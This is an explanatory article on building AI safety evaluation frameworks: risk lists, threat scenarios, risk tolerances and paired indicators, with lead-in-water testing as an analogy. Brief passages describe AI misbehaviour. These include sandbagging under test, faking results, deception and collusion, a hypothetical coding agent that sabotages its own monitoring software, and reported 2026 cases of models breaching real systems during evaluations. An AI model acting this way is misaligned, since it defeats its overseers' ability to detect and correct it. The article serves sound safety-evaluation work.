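# How to design AI safety evaluation frameworks for different types of risk

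## What an evaluation framework is made of

An AI safety evaluation framework is a document that links the named risks of an AI system to indicators, standards, test methods and the decisions that follow from results. Most come from the companies that build the most capable models, under names such as responsible scaling policy, preparedness framework or frontier safety framework. A company uses its framework to decide whether it can release a model, what protections the model needs first, and when to halt work on it. The European Union and California now refer to such documents in their rules for AI developers.

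The models in question are frontier models, which the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also includes models at the frontier of a specialised field, and agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) that run on such models. Its definition sets no fixed amount of training compute. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was a frontier model in the summer of 2025. Because the boundary moves, a framework that covers only named models soon goes out of date.

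### Four parts, in the case of lead in drinking water

Safety testing in older fields, such as testing drinking water for lead, separates the indicator, the acceptance standard, the test-quality standard and the test method.

The indicator is something measurable that stands in for the risk. Here the risk is damage to children's brains, which an inspector can't measure when visiting a home, so the indicator is the concentration of lead in the tap water, in micrograms per litre (µg/l).

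An acceptance standard states which results are acceptable. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/2184* (2020), the limit for lead in drinking water is 10 µg/l, falling to 5 µg/l by 12 January 2036. Measurement alone could not have determined these limits. According to the directive's preamble, the World Health Organization had recommended keeping the existing limit while getting lead as low as reasonably practicable, but the Union chose to lower the limit.

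The test-quality standard sets how good a test must be before its result counts. For lead, an inspector takes a random daytime sample of one litre at the consumer's tap, without flushing it. Water that stands in lead pipes takes up lead, so running the tap for a minute first would lower the reading without making anyone safer. The laboratory's method must be able to quantify lead down to 30% of the limit, and its uncertainty at the limit may not exceed 30%. The Union also forbids treating that uncertainty as extra tolerance, so a reading of 11 µg/l is over the limit even though the true value might be 9.

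The last part is the test method, the procedure for measuring a contaminant in a litre of water. The Union prescribes the procedure for the bacterium *E. coli*, but for lead it allows any laboratory assay that meets the quality rules, such as mass spectrometry.

A limit means little without its sampling rules, as a comparison with the United States shows. American utilities are still held to an "action level" of 15 µg/l, according to the engineering firm CDM Smith. The federal environmental agency has lowered it for the years ahead to 10 µg/l, the same figure as the European limit (EPA, 2024). But an American first-draw sample comes from water that has stood in the pipes for at least six hours, under the federal rule reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller. At homes with lead service lines, utilities will have to take the first and the fifth litre and count the higher result,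 according to Montana DEQ's *LCRi FAQ*. They then compare the 90th percentile of their results with the action level, so up to a tenth of samples may exceed it. The same pipes could therefore pass under one set of rules and fail under the other. The American figure is also a threshold, meaning a value at which a stated action becomes due. A utility that exceeds it has to take steps to reduce the lead.

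### The same parts for a cyberattack risk

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary developer. It is an illustration, and METR does not present it as its ideal framework. One risk it covers is a model that can carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own, at no greater cost than hiring human experts. The table compares METR's treatment of that risk with the European rules for lead. METR leaves the test method largely open, so the last row gives one possible method.

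| Part | Lead in drinking water | Cyberattack capability |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Concentration at the tap | Length of hacking challenge, in hours of a median expert's time, that the model solves half the time |
| Acceptance standard | At most 10 µg/l, later 5 µg/l | Under eight hours, or longer with stated protections in place |
| Test-quality standard | One unflushed litre; uncertainty of at most 30% | Qualified evaluators, strong elicitation, reproducible results, a safety margin |
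| Test method | Any assay that meets the quality rules | Hacking challenges that experts have also attempted against the clock, with several runs per challenge |

A developer whose model reaches the eight-hour threshold must first have security good enough to stop most attackers from stealing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Before release, the developer must also check the identity of users who want advanced hacking functions, monitor for criminal use, and make its best effort to prevent harmful answers through training and filtering.

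Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance with prompts, tools, computing time or further training. It is meant to keep an evaluation from understating what the model can do. An evaluator who gives the model one attempt and no tools will get a low score, which is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do with the model.

The analogy doesn't extend to the evidence behind the limit. Decades of medical research connect lead in the blood with harm to people, but no comparable evidence connects eight-hour hacking challenges with damage in the world. METR also warns that the protections it lists may be insufficient for the risk. Eight hours is a reasoned guess, and a developer who copies it should record it as one.

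### Scores without standards, thresholds without tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring, which lets evaluators repeat a test and compare models. Running one gives a value for an indicator. Suppose a company announces that its model scored 60% on a set of virology questions and calls the result reassuring. Readers can't judge whether it is, because the company never said what score would have been alarming, or why. Adding a cut-off helps only if there is a reason for it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), many company frameworks draw no explicit link between a capability and its possible effect in the world.

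In one risk tier of METR's draft, a benchmark score comes close to replacing the standard. The tier covers models that make non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a chemical or biological weapon that kills more than 100 people. METR presumes that a model has reached this tier if it does about as well on biology benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Their developers had concluded only that these systems might have reached a comparable level, and had added protections as a precaution. The score therefore marks the point at which three companies became worried, and its relation to the 100-death threshold is unknown. This seems defensible as a stopgap, since METR also states what would overturn the presumption, such as a laboratory study of how much such a model helps people.

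The reverse fault is a threshold for which no test exists. Microsoft's framework rates a model "high" if, among other things, the model gives "meaningful uplift" to a medium-skilled person trying to develop and deliver a known weapon. Uplift means how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already have. Researchers can measure it, but the framework gives no figure for "meaningful", so two evaluators with the same data could disagree about whether the model had reached the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that all twelve companies it assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and that many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

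The flexibility of qualitative thresholds mainly serves the company that sets them, because outsiders cannot tell when it has crossed one and its own staff may not agree either. Microsoft argues that such thresholds leave room for judgement while the science is young, and this argument has some merit. The UK government wanted thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them, but it conceded in the same document that evaluators probably could not yet devise tests to detect every identified risk reliably. It suggested that companies also draw on expert forecasts and on unexpected results from exploratory testing.

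European water law offers a more honest way to handle a missing test. The EU set a limit of 0.50 µg/l for total PFAS, a large family of persistent industrial chemicals, but the limit would apply only once technical guidelines for monitoring existed. An AI developer can likewise mark a threshold as untestable for now and name the evidence it will rely on in the meantime. METR's draft roughly takes the first step for harmful manipulation, with a bracketed note telling the developer to define a measurable tier. The precedent only partly applies to AI, because a company can postpone a model's release until it has a way to test it, while households need water every day, with or without a PFAS test.

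### Capability, propensity and safeguard evaluations

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when evaluators help it do its best. They might give it software tools and many attempts at a set of hacking challenges, then count how many it solves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue brief from an industry body, places these tests after a model has learned to follow instructions but before its developer adds safety guardrails, when the model is usually most capable. Uplift studies, which the Forum lists separately, measure how much a model helps people. One group attempts a task with the model while another has, say, only web search.

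A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. For example, an evaluator could assign a programming job that the model cannot finish honestly and record how often it fakes the result. The Forum's taxonomy has no category for this, but METR, in its draft, asks developers to consider propensities, including deception, power-seeking and collusion with other AI systems. How much the omission matters depends on the risk. In weapons misuse, a human supplies the intent, so the main question about the model is what it can do. If the concern is that a model will sabotage its developer's work, its inclinations matter as much as its skill.

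A safeguard evaluation tests the protections around the model. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, try to trick the finished model into giving weapons instructions, and the evaluator records how often they succeed. The Forum advises developers to repeat these tests when they change the protections or the training data, train the model further, add a tool, or build the model into a larger system.

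Mixing capability results with safeguard results can make a model look safer than it is. Microsoft's "low" level for weapons risk includes a model that does not respond to queries about developing and delivering an attack. Read literally, this would include a model that has dangerous knowledge but refuses to share it, even if a clever prompt might get past its refusals. Microsoft separately commits to drawing out its models' full capabilities, which reduces the danger, but a refusal is a safeguard result and should not be used to define a capability level.

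### Where company frameworks came from

METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. In late October, before hosting an international AI safety summit, the UK government published its guide for companies. The guide described "responsible capability scaling," in which a company sets thresholds in advance, commits to specific protections at each, and is ready to pause if the protections are missing. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks, and by August 2024 METR had three policies to compare.

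Governments had meanwhile secured promises from more companies to do what a few already did. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates to 21 May. The companies promised to publish a safety framework, and four more joined later. Some were slow to publish one or never did. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

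The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR (2025) had listed the same twelve that March. The policies' contents have changed faster than their number. For example, METR analysed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by the time of METR's *Published company policies*.

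All twelve policies include protections at deployment, some form of accountability and a plan for updates, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Only nine set capability thresholds. Eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to eliciting a model's full capabilities. On METR's reading, only Magic and xAI set thresholds without making that last commitment, so their policies have a limit and a test but no rule against testing in a way that understates what the model can do. METR also singles them out for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

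A framework can include an element without handling it well. Stelling and colleagues scored the same companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. The scores cover only written commitments, so a careful company with a terse document would score badly, but readers who want to hold a company to its commitments have only the document to rely on.

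### The order of the work

A designer first chooses the risks and describes how each harm would come about, because each indicator must stand in for something specific. The next step is to set limits on acceptable risk, before anyone has seen a result. A company that states no limit still accepts some level of risk through the protections it chooses, and Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders then have difficulty scrutinising that level or noticing when it rises.

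After setting limits, the designer chooses key risk indicators, which measure how dangerous the model is, and key control indicators, which measure how strong its protections are. Testing comes next, and the limit determines how sensitive the test must be. For example, when Europe halves its limit for lead, laboratories will have to be able to quantify 1.5 µg/l, whereas 3 µg/l is enough now. A designer who can't find an adequate test for a threshold has to rewrite the threshold or name other evidence.

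Then the company decides whether to release the model, add protections and reassess, or hold it back. Finally, someone who did not do the work checks it, so the limits, protocol and results must all be in writing. The published frameworks are weak on this last step, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

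## Choosing the risks and describing how each harm would happen

A company cannot test a model for every harm that people have attributed to AI, so a framework needs a rule for what goes on its list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains an explicit one. OpenAI tracks a capability closely, with tests before each major release, if the capability creates a risk that meets five criteria:

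- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: it can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: the same kind of actor could not have caused the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
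- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could avert it.

OpenAI judges that three capabilities meet the criteria for tracking: cyberattack, AI self-improvement, and help with biological and chemical weapons. It puts five more into "research categories", which it studies but does not yet track. Nuclear and radiological weapons are in this second group because governments classify much of the necessary expertise and nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

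*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, lists criteria close to OpenAI's but leaves out measurability. That seems better for deciding which risks to include, because how dangerous a capability is doesn't depend on whether a test for it exists, and a company that drops the risks it can't measure will be left with those that are easiest to test. OpenAI has a practical reason for requiring measurability, since a threshold can't trigger any action without a test. It also keeps track of untestable risks in its research categories, but promises to do much less about them.

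### Three lists compared

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign under the EU AI Act, requires signatories always to assess four risks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives major accidents and harm to democratic processes as examples.

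The Shanghai AI Laboratory's list in version F1.5 of AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* has seven entries, and the laboratory tests all of them.

| Risk | OpenAI, 2025 | EU Code | F1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Named | Tested |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | Named | No entry |
| Cyberattack | Tracked | Named | Tested |
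| Automated AI research | Tracked | No separate entry | Tested |
| Loss of control | Four research categories, including self-replication and undermining safeguards | Named | Tested as scheming and as self-replication |
| Manipulation | Left out | Named | Tested |
| Fraud by groups of AI agents | No entry | No separate entry | Tested |

All three lists include cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. They differ most on manipulation. OpenAI tracked persuasion until 2025, then removed it, arguing that it did not meet the criteria and that many of the problems it poses need society-wide solutions. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework.

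OpenAI has since put manipulation on a second list, though it still leaves it off the first. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to meet its legal duties in California and Europe. The framework covers the same four risks as the EU Code and sets a far lower bar for severity, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Both lists apply to the same models, and the difference between them has less to do with the evidence about persuasion than with how severe harm is defined and what regulators require. A designer should therefore write down the severity bar before arguing about individual risks.

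These lists also go out of date. OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* by August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company was still applying the framework's cybersecurity threshold on 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, an assessment of a new model.

### What 272 experts ranked highest

A designer might prefer to take priorities from a wider group than one company's staff. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks for the next five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their ratings.

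If organisations took no further measures against AI risks, the experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities (a broad category that includes deception, weapons design and self-replication) and competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states). Both averaged 3.49 on a five-point scale. Weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information came next. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of a catastrophic outcome and competitive dynamics 16.6%, though the confidence intervals overlap.

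The percentages should be read with caution. The experts put at least a 10% chance of catastrophe on 18 of the 24 risks and more than 5% on the rest. Together, these estimates imply an average of more than two catastrophes by late 2030, unless the experts counted the same event under several headings. The total is probably high partly because the definition counts either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, and the financial threshold is much easier to reach. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief and warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line.

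The ranking is still useful, partly because it shows how much of the problem lies outside model testing. Testing one company's model, for example, cannot measure a race between companies. MIT's summary of the survey, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that guardrails on models may not be enough for such structural problems and also suggests competition policy and labour protections. A framework can leave these risks to others, but it should list them and identify who is dealing with them.

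### Writing a threat scenario

A risk category such as "cyberattack" is too broad to test. A threat scenario narrows it by stating who acts, what they want, the steps they must complete, and which step now stops most attempts. It also states what the model would contribute, what harm would follow, and what the same people could do without the model.

In an invented case, four criminals who can run ready-made hacking tools but can't write their own want to extort money from a chain of hospitals. They have to choose a target, get into its network, move from the first machine to the servers that hold records and backups, lock the data and collect a ransom. Suppose most such groups fail on the way to the backups because the network raises alarms and each obstacle calls for a specialist. The model would help at that stage by finding a route and adapting when something blocks it. The hospitals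 would then lose patient records for weeks, which would delay treatment and perhaps cause deaths. Without the model, the group could pay a specialist or settle for a poorly defended target.

The step that stops most attempts matters so much because the chances of success at each step multiply. If the group has a 90% chance at each of the other four steps, provided it gets that far, and a 2% chance of reaching the backups, its overall chance is 0.9⁴ × 0.02, or about 1.3%. A model that made the four easy steps certain would raise this only to 2%, while one that raised the chance of reaching the backups to 20% would raise it to about 13%. An evaluator therefore learns little about the risk by testing whether the model can write a convincing ransom note, because that step stops few attempts.

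The Frontier Model Forum says analysts can start with a catastrophe and ask how a model might enable it, or start with a capability and ask what harm it could lead to. Good threat modelling usually combines the two. To find the hard step, analysts can consult specialists, study past attacks or run tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a hypothetical attack. OpenAI divides the process of creating and using a biological weapon into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release, and tests for sensitive information at each stage.

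The same form works when the model is the actor. Suppose a coding agent at an AI company maintains the software that monitors other agents. It inserts a subtle flaw, reviewers miss it, and later agents act unobserved. The hard step is getting the flaw past review, and the comparison is with a dishonest employee or an ordinary bug.

### Five questions that shape the tests

The evaluations needed depend on whether a person or the model would cause the harm. Capability evaluations and uplift studies are enough to assess the model's role in harm caused by a person, but the evaluator also needs propensity evaluations if the model itself would cause the harm. OpenAI plans separate protections against malicious users and misaligned models, and some risks, such as cyberattack, need both.

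A model could behave differently because evaluators are testing it. OpenAI calls test behaviour "sandbagging" when it departs significantly from performance under real conditions. It proposes either finding an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

When and how long to test for a harm depends on how soon it appears and whether it can be repaired. A company can learn from small, early incidents if they are visible and repairable. A pandemic would be visible but not repairable, so testing for this risk has to come before release. Emotional dependence on a chatbot may take months to appear, so an hour-long test will miss it.

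The comparison group shows what people can do without the model. OpenAI compares novices who use a model with novices who have unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Fixing the date keeps the baseline from rising with each generation of models, but the comparison is awkward to run because participants today are used to newer tools.

A safety test can itself do harm, as happened in 2026. An unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

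The table lists answers to the questions for five types of risk. These answers are judgements about typical cases and may differ for a particular scenario.

| Risk type | Person or model? | Different under test? | Harm shows soon? | Without the model? | Could the test do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Person | Possibly, by underperforming | The attack does; preparation stays hidden | Trained experts can do much of the work; novices usually fail | Yes, through dangerous materials or published instructions |
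| Cyberattack | Either | Possibly | Often, though intruders can stay hidden for months | Skilled teams already attack; cost and scale would change | Yes, if an agent reaches real systems |
| Loss of oversight | Model | Yes; this is the central difficulty | Often not, because concealment is part of the harm | A dishonest employee is the nearest comparison | Yes, if the agent has real access |
| Automated AI research | Model, usually on the developer's instructions | Possibly, by underperforming | Faster research does; the harm comes later, through other risks | Human researchers at their usual pace | Little, unless the agent can change real training runs |
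| Manipulation and harm to users | Either | Possibly | Often slowly, over many conversations | Advertisers, propagandists and fraudsters already persuade people | Yes, to the participants |

### How the list goes wrong

The most obvious failure is to leave out a risk. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's 2025 framework had downgraded or excluded key risk areas. OpenAI had at least given its reasons, so readers could dispute them. An unexplained omission is harder to notice. For example, F1.5 lists accidents in critical infrastructure as one of four broad domains of risk, but none of the seven tested entries clearly corresponds to them.

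Merging two risks into one category can hide one of them. In 2025, OpenAI split its "model autonomy" category because self-improvement, long unsupervised tasks and self-replication pose different dangers and need different tests. It still has one category for biological and chemical weapons, and uses biological tests to indicate the risk of both because biological attacks could be worse. This is a sensible way to ration effort, but if a model were better at chemistry than at biology, these tests would understate the chemical risk.

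A framework can also merge two risks by making the safeguards against one depend on the capability measured for the other. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, points out that cyber capability is the only one that triggers safeguards against a misaligned model. A model with modest hacking skills might still deceive its overseers. OpenAI also mentions a broader trigger, high capability in any tracked category, but only as a potential response.

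Harms with indirect causes are the hardest to list. The first version of Anthropic's policy defined a catastrophe as devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Kasirzadeh (2024) objected in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* that a model might contribute indirectly, for instance by setting off an arms race between states or by slowly eroding trust in democratic institutions. Several models together might also cause harm that none could cause alone, so a company that judges each model separately could miss the danger.

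Her article raises four further problems. The policy gave no rigorous reason for its figures on deaths and damage, and its highest safety levels had no definite upper bound. Red-teaming cannot cover every misuse, and the policy did not ensure that developers would be held accountable for rating a model too low. She suggests simulating how models interact and tracing long causal chains, but doubts that either method would be reliable alone. Until better methods exist, she wants developers to apply wider safety margins, release models in stages and bear the burden of proving them safe.

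The objection about combinations is easier to answer than the one about arms races. A threat scenario can list the other tools an attacker would use, as the Forum recommends, and those tools can include other companies' models. No test of a model will measure an arms race. Still, indirect harm is no reason to exclude a risk automatically. OpenAI already tracks self-improvement, mainly because faster research could bring new dangers before anyone is ready for them. Its 2026 document also refers to a model "materially" contributing to harm, which is a looser standard than direct causation, but its numerical threshold still applies to a single incident and so does not cover harm that builds up gradually.

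Open-ended expert probing partly remedies all these failures. The company gives specialists time with the model and asks them to look for harms that nobody has listed. Some of these specialists should come from fields the current list doesn't cover, since a biologist is unlikely to notice a new kind of financial fraud. The designer then writes up each credible finding as a threat scenario and applies the selection criteria to it. OpenAI's "deep dives" also use outside experts, but mainly to check whether a model has reached an existing threshold.

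Kasirzadeh's doubts about red-teaming apply here too. The results depend on the testers' skill and imagination, and users will try things the testers did not. Red-teaming can identify risks to add to the list, but failing to find a harm is a weak reason to remove one. Some developers also study how people use their models after release, which can reveal harms that no specialist thought to look for.

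## Setting limits and choosing indicators

A threat scenario describes how a harm could happen, but not how much risk of that harm a company should accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues for setting this limit before testing starts, because a company that already has its results and a product ready to sell has a strong incentive to judge them acceptable.

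### From a risk tolerance to paired indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and nuclear power to turn a limit on harm into limits on test results. It starts with a risk tolerance, the most risk the developer or regulator will accept. Ideally, the tolerance combines a probability with a severity over a period, such as a maximum yearly chance of causing a given amount of economic damage. If nobody can quantify the severity, the developer can set a probability for a described event instead. The paper's example is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

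A tolerance of ten per cent sounds lax beside the American limit for airliners, which allows a failure that prevents safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight hours. That is once in about 114,000 years for one plane in constant flight, but once in about 11 years if 10,000 planes are always in the air. Whoever sets a tolerance therefore has to state whether it covers one model, one company's products or the whole industry.

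Both papers argue that regulators should ideally set the figure, because most of the people at risk are not the company's customers or shareholders. Campos and colleagues found no developer that had stated such a tolerance, and they want companies to write down their own until regulators act.

The next step is a risk model, which breaks a threat scenario into steps and estimates the probability of each. Engineers in older industries work forwards from a first fault to its possible consequences (an event tree) and backwards from a disaster to its possible causes (a fault tree). They can often take their probabilities from records of failed parts, whereas AI developers mostly have to ask experts. For example, a panel could estimate which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company rose by ten percentage points. Those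 tasks would make a useful benchmark because the panel would have linked the score to a change in real-world risk before anyone ran the test.

The developer then uses the risk model to choose pairs of indicators, each matching a key risk indicator (KRI) for the AI model with a key control indicator (KCI) for its protections. The developer writes each pair as a rule that if the KRI reaches its threshold, the KCI must reach its own. Fixing any two of the risk tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determines the third. For a given tolerance, a developer that can't strengthen its protections therefore has to limit the model's capability. Campos and colleagues add that few protections exist against the gravest risks, so in practice capability is usually what a developer can vary. If the protections can't reach the required level, the developer has to stop development until they can.

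A developer can do most of this work before the final training run, including setting the risk tolerance, building the risk model and choosing the thresholds. Measurement and open-ended probing come later.

Company frameworks already have a rough version of the pairing. The Frontier Model Forum found that its members use one threshold for a dangerous ability and another for whether the model is safe enough with protections in place. The second is usually vaguer. For instance, OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which gives an evaluator no figure to test against.

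### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20 groups a year attempt a certain attack, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The yearly risk is 20 × 0.00001 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. A regulator is willing to let a new model raise that risk by 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

If the model multiplies each group's chance of success by *m*, it adds 0.0002 × (*m* − 1) to the yearly risk. The limit on *m* follows:

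0.0002 × (*m* − 1) ≤ 0.0001, so *m* ≤ 1.5

The KRI is this multiplier, and its threshold is 1.5 if the model has no safeguards. Suppose safeguards prevent the model from helping with 80% of attempts. Only four groups a year then benefit, so the added risk is 4 × 0.00001 × (*m* − 1), and the threshold rises to 3.5. It can be higher because fewer attackers can use the model.

With 200 attempts a year and no safeguards, the added risk is 0.002 × (*m* − 1), and the limit falls to 1.05. The model and the tolerance are the same, so the limit is lower only because more people want to carry out the attack, and testing the model cannot measure how many do.

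The same equation gives the KCI threshold for any value of the KRI:

| If the model multiplies success by | Safeguards must deny help to (20 attempts a year) | Safeguards must deny help to (200 attempts a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | no attempts | 90% of attempts |
| 2 | 50% | 95% |
| 3.5 | 80% | 98% |
| 6 | 90% | 99% |
| 11 | 95% | 99.5% |

The success rate is even harder to estimate than the number of attempts. If the chance of a success is 1 in 5,000 a year, analysts would wait 5,000 years on average to see one, so they can only estimate the rate by judgement. If the true chance per attempt is ten times higher than the estimate, the limit without safeguards is 1.05. If it is ten times lower, the limit is 6. Reporting "1.5" without this range overstates how precisely anyone knows the limit.

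The cautious end of the range may also be impossible to test. If a fifth of the participants in an uplift study could complete a practice task without the model, researchers would need about 290 people in each group to detect a rise to 30% (a multiplier of 1.5) at 5% significance and 80% power. To detect a rise to 21% (a multiplier of 1.05), they would need more than 25,000 in each group. A company that believes there may be 200 attempts a year can't use such a study to show that its model is harmless. It has to rely on safeguards or on other evidence, such as a step in the attack that the model clearly can't help with.

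The equation also leaves out the possibility that a model could lead more people to try. Ten extra groups, each with the ordinary 1 in 100,000 chance, would add 10 × 0.00001 = 0.0001 and use up the whole tolerance, even if the model improved nobody's odds. An uplift study would not detect this effect because it recruits its participants and assigns them the task.

The calculation is still useful because it shows which inputs matter most and lets a critic dispute the number of attackers instead of arguing about whether a model seems dangerous. A designer should run it across the plausible range of each input and publish the range along with the chosen threshold.

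Other risks need different terms in the equation. Sabotage by an agent against its developer involves no attackers to count, so the analyst would multiply the number of tasks agents perform, the chance that an agent attempts sabotage during a task, and the chance that monitoring misses the attempt. The key risk indicator then comes from a propensity evaluation, and the key control indicator is the share of attempts that monitors catch. For harm to users, the main terms are the number of users and the chance that each is seriously harmed, so a fixed limit on the total number of people harmed allows less risk per user as the product grows. Automated AI research is the hardest case because much of the harm would come through other risks that faster progress brings sooner.

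### Three ways to state a limit

A limit can be a probability of harm, as in the worked example. Koessler and colleagues consider this the most principled form because it refers directly to what society wants to avoid. It also puts different risks in the same units. Without common units, a company could accept a much higher chance of mass death from a cyberattack than from a biological weapon because different teams wrote the two thresholds. And a limit on harm leaves developers free to choose the protections, which is useful while the best ones are still unknown.

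British nuclear regulation, for example, sets such limits in layers. A risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle common in safety law. They must keep adding protections until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Critics find the principle vague and fear that it stifles innovation, but it gives operators a reason to keep improving safety after they meet the minimum.

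The severity needs as much care as the probability. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring and regulating AI risk, defines risk as expected harm, the sum of each outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. On that definition, a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths equals one certain death. Many people would regard the first as worse, since a society can absorb one death far more easily than 10,000. When regulators limit deaths, they more often set several pairs of severity and probability, so that they can require a lower probability for a larger disaster.

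The main objection to limits based on the probability of harm is that nobody can yet estimate that probability reliably for AI. Koessler and colleagues also warn that such limits give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. This worry is serious because a company could bring the worked example within its tolerance by assuming fewer attackers, without changing the model. Outside review of the inputs would help, though reviewers may have no better data.

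Capability thresholds avoid much of this difficulty because evaluators can test for them. A threshold such as "solves hacking challenges that take an expert eight hours" refers only to the model, and a company can check it before any harm occurs. Most company frameworks rely on such thresholds. In their review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) object that these thresholds mostly capture whether a harm is possible and often neglect outside factors, such as who the attackers are. This makes it difficult to justify a particular protection or say how strong it must be. They also find capability thresholds poorly suited to harms that a model's performance doesn't reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

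Koessler and colleagues stress that capability thresholds can be too strict if they ignore likelihood, because the world may have other defences. Thresholds can also be too lax, for example when a company assumes that 20 groups want to carry out an attack and there are actually 200.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using both forms. A company would state how much risk it accepts, use that to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding about a model. Risk estimates would inform these decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve. This seems the best arrangement for now. The estimates are too uncertain to decide a release alone, but making them forces the company to explain why its capability threshold is eight hours rather than two or forty.

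The third form adds an early-warning line below a hard line. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a proposed roadmap for trustworthy AI, calls these the yellow line and the red line. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, and those above it more rigorous assurance. The Shanghai AI Laboratory built its framework on this idea. A model in the green zone can go into routine use with continued monitoring, and one in the yellow zone needs stronger protections and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer suspends development or deployment until it has reduced the risk.

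An early warning line gives a company time to build protections. It also makes a hard line more credible, because a company that has prepared for the hard line has less reason to move it. The designer still has to define both lines, either as a probability of harm or as a capability, so this approach has the problems of whichever definition the designer picks.

Early results from Shanghai AI Lab show that the usefulness of a yellow line depends heavily on where it is set. The lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models available by July 2025, none of which crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and a warning that applies to most models doesn't help a company decide which one needs attention first. The tests for biological and chemical risks were inconclusive, and the lab could not rule out that most models were in the yellow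 zone. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattack, but that result is a poor guide to newer systems, as the Hugging Face breach showed about a year later.

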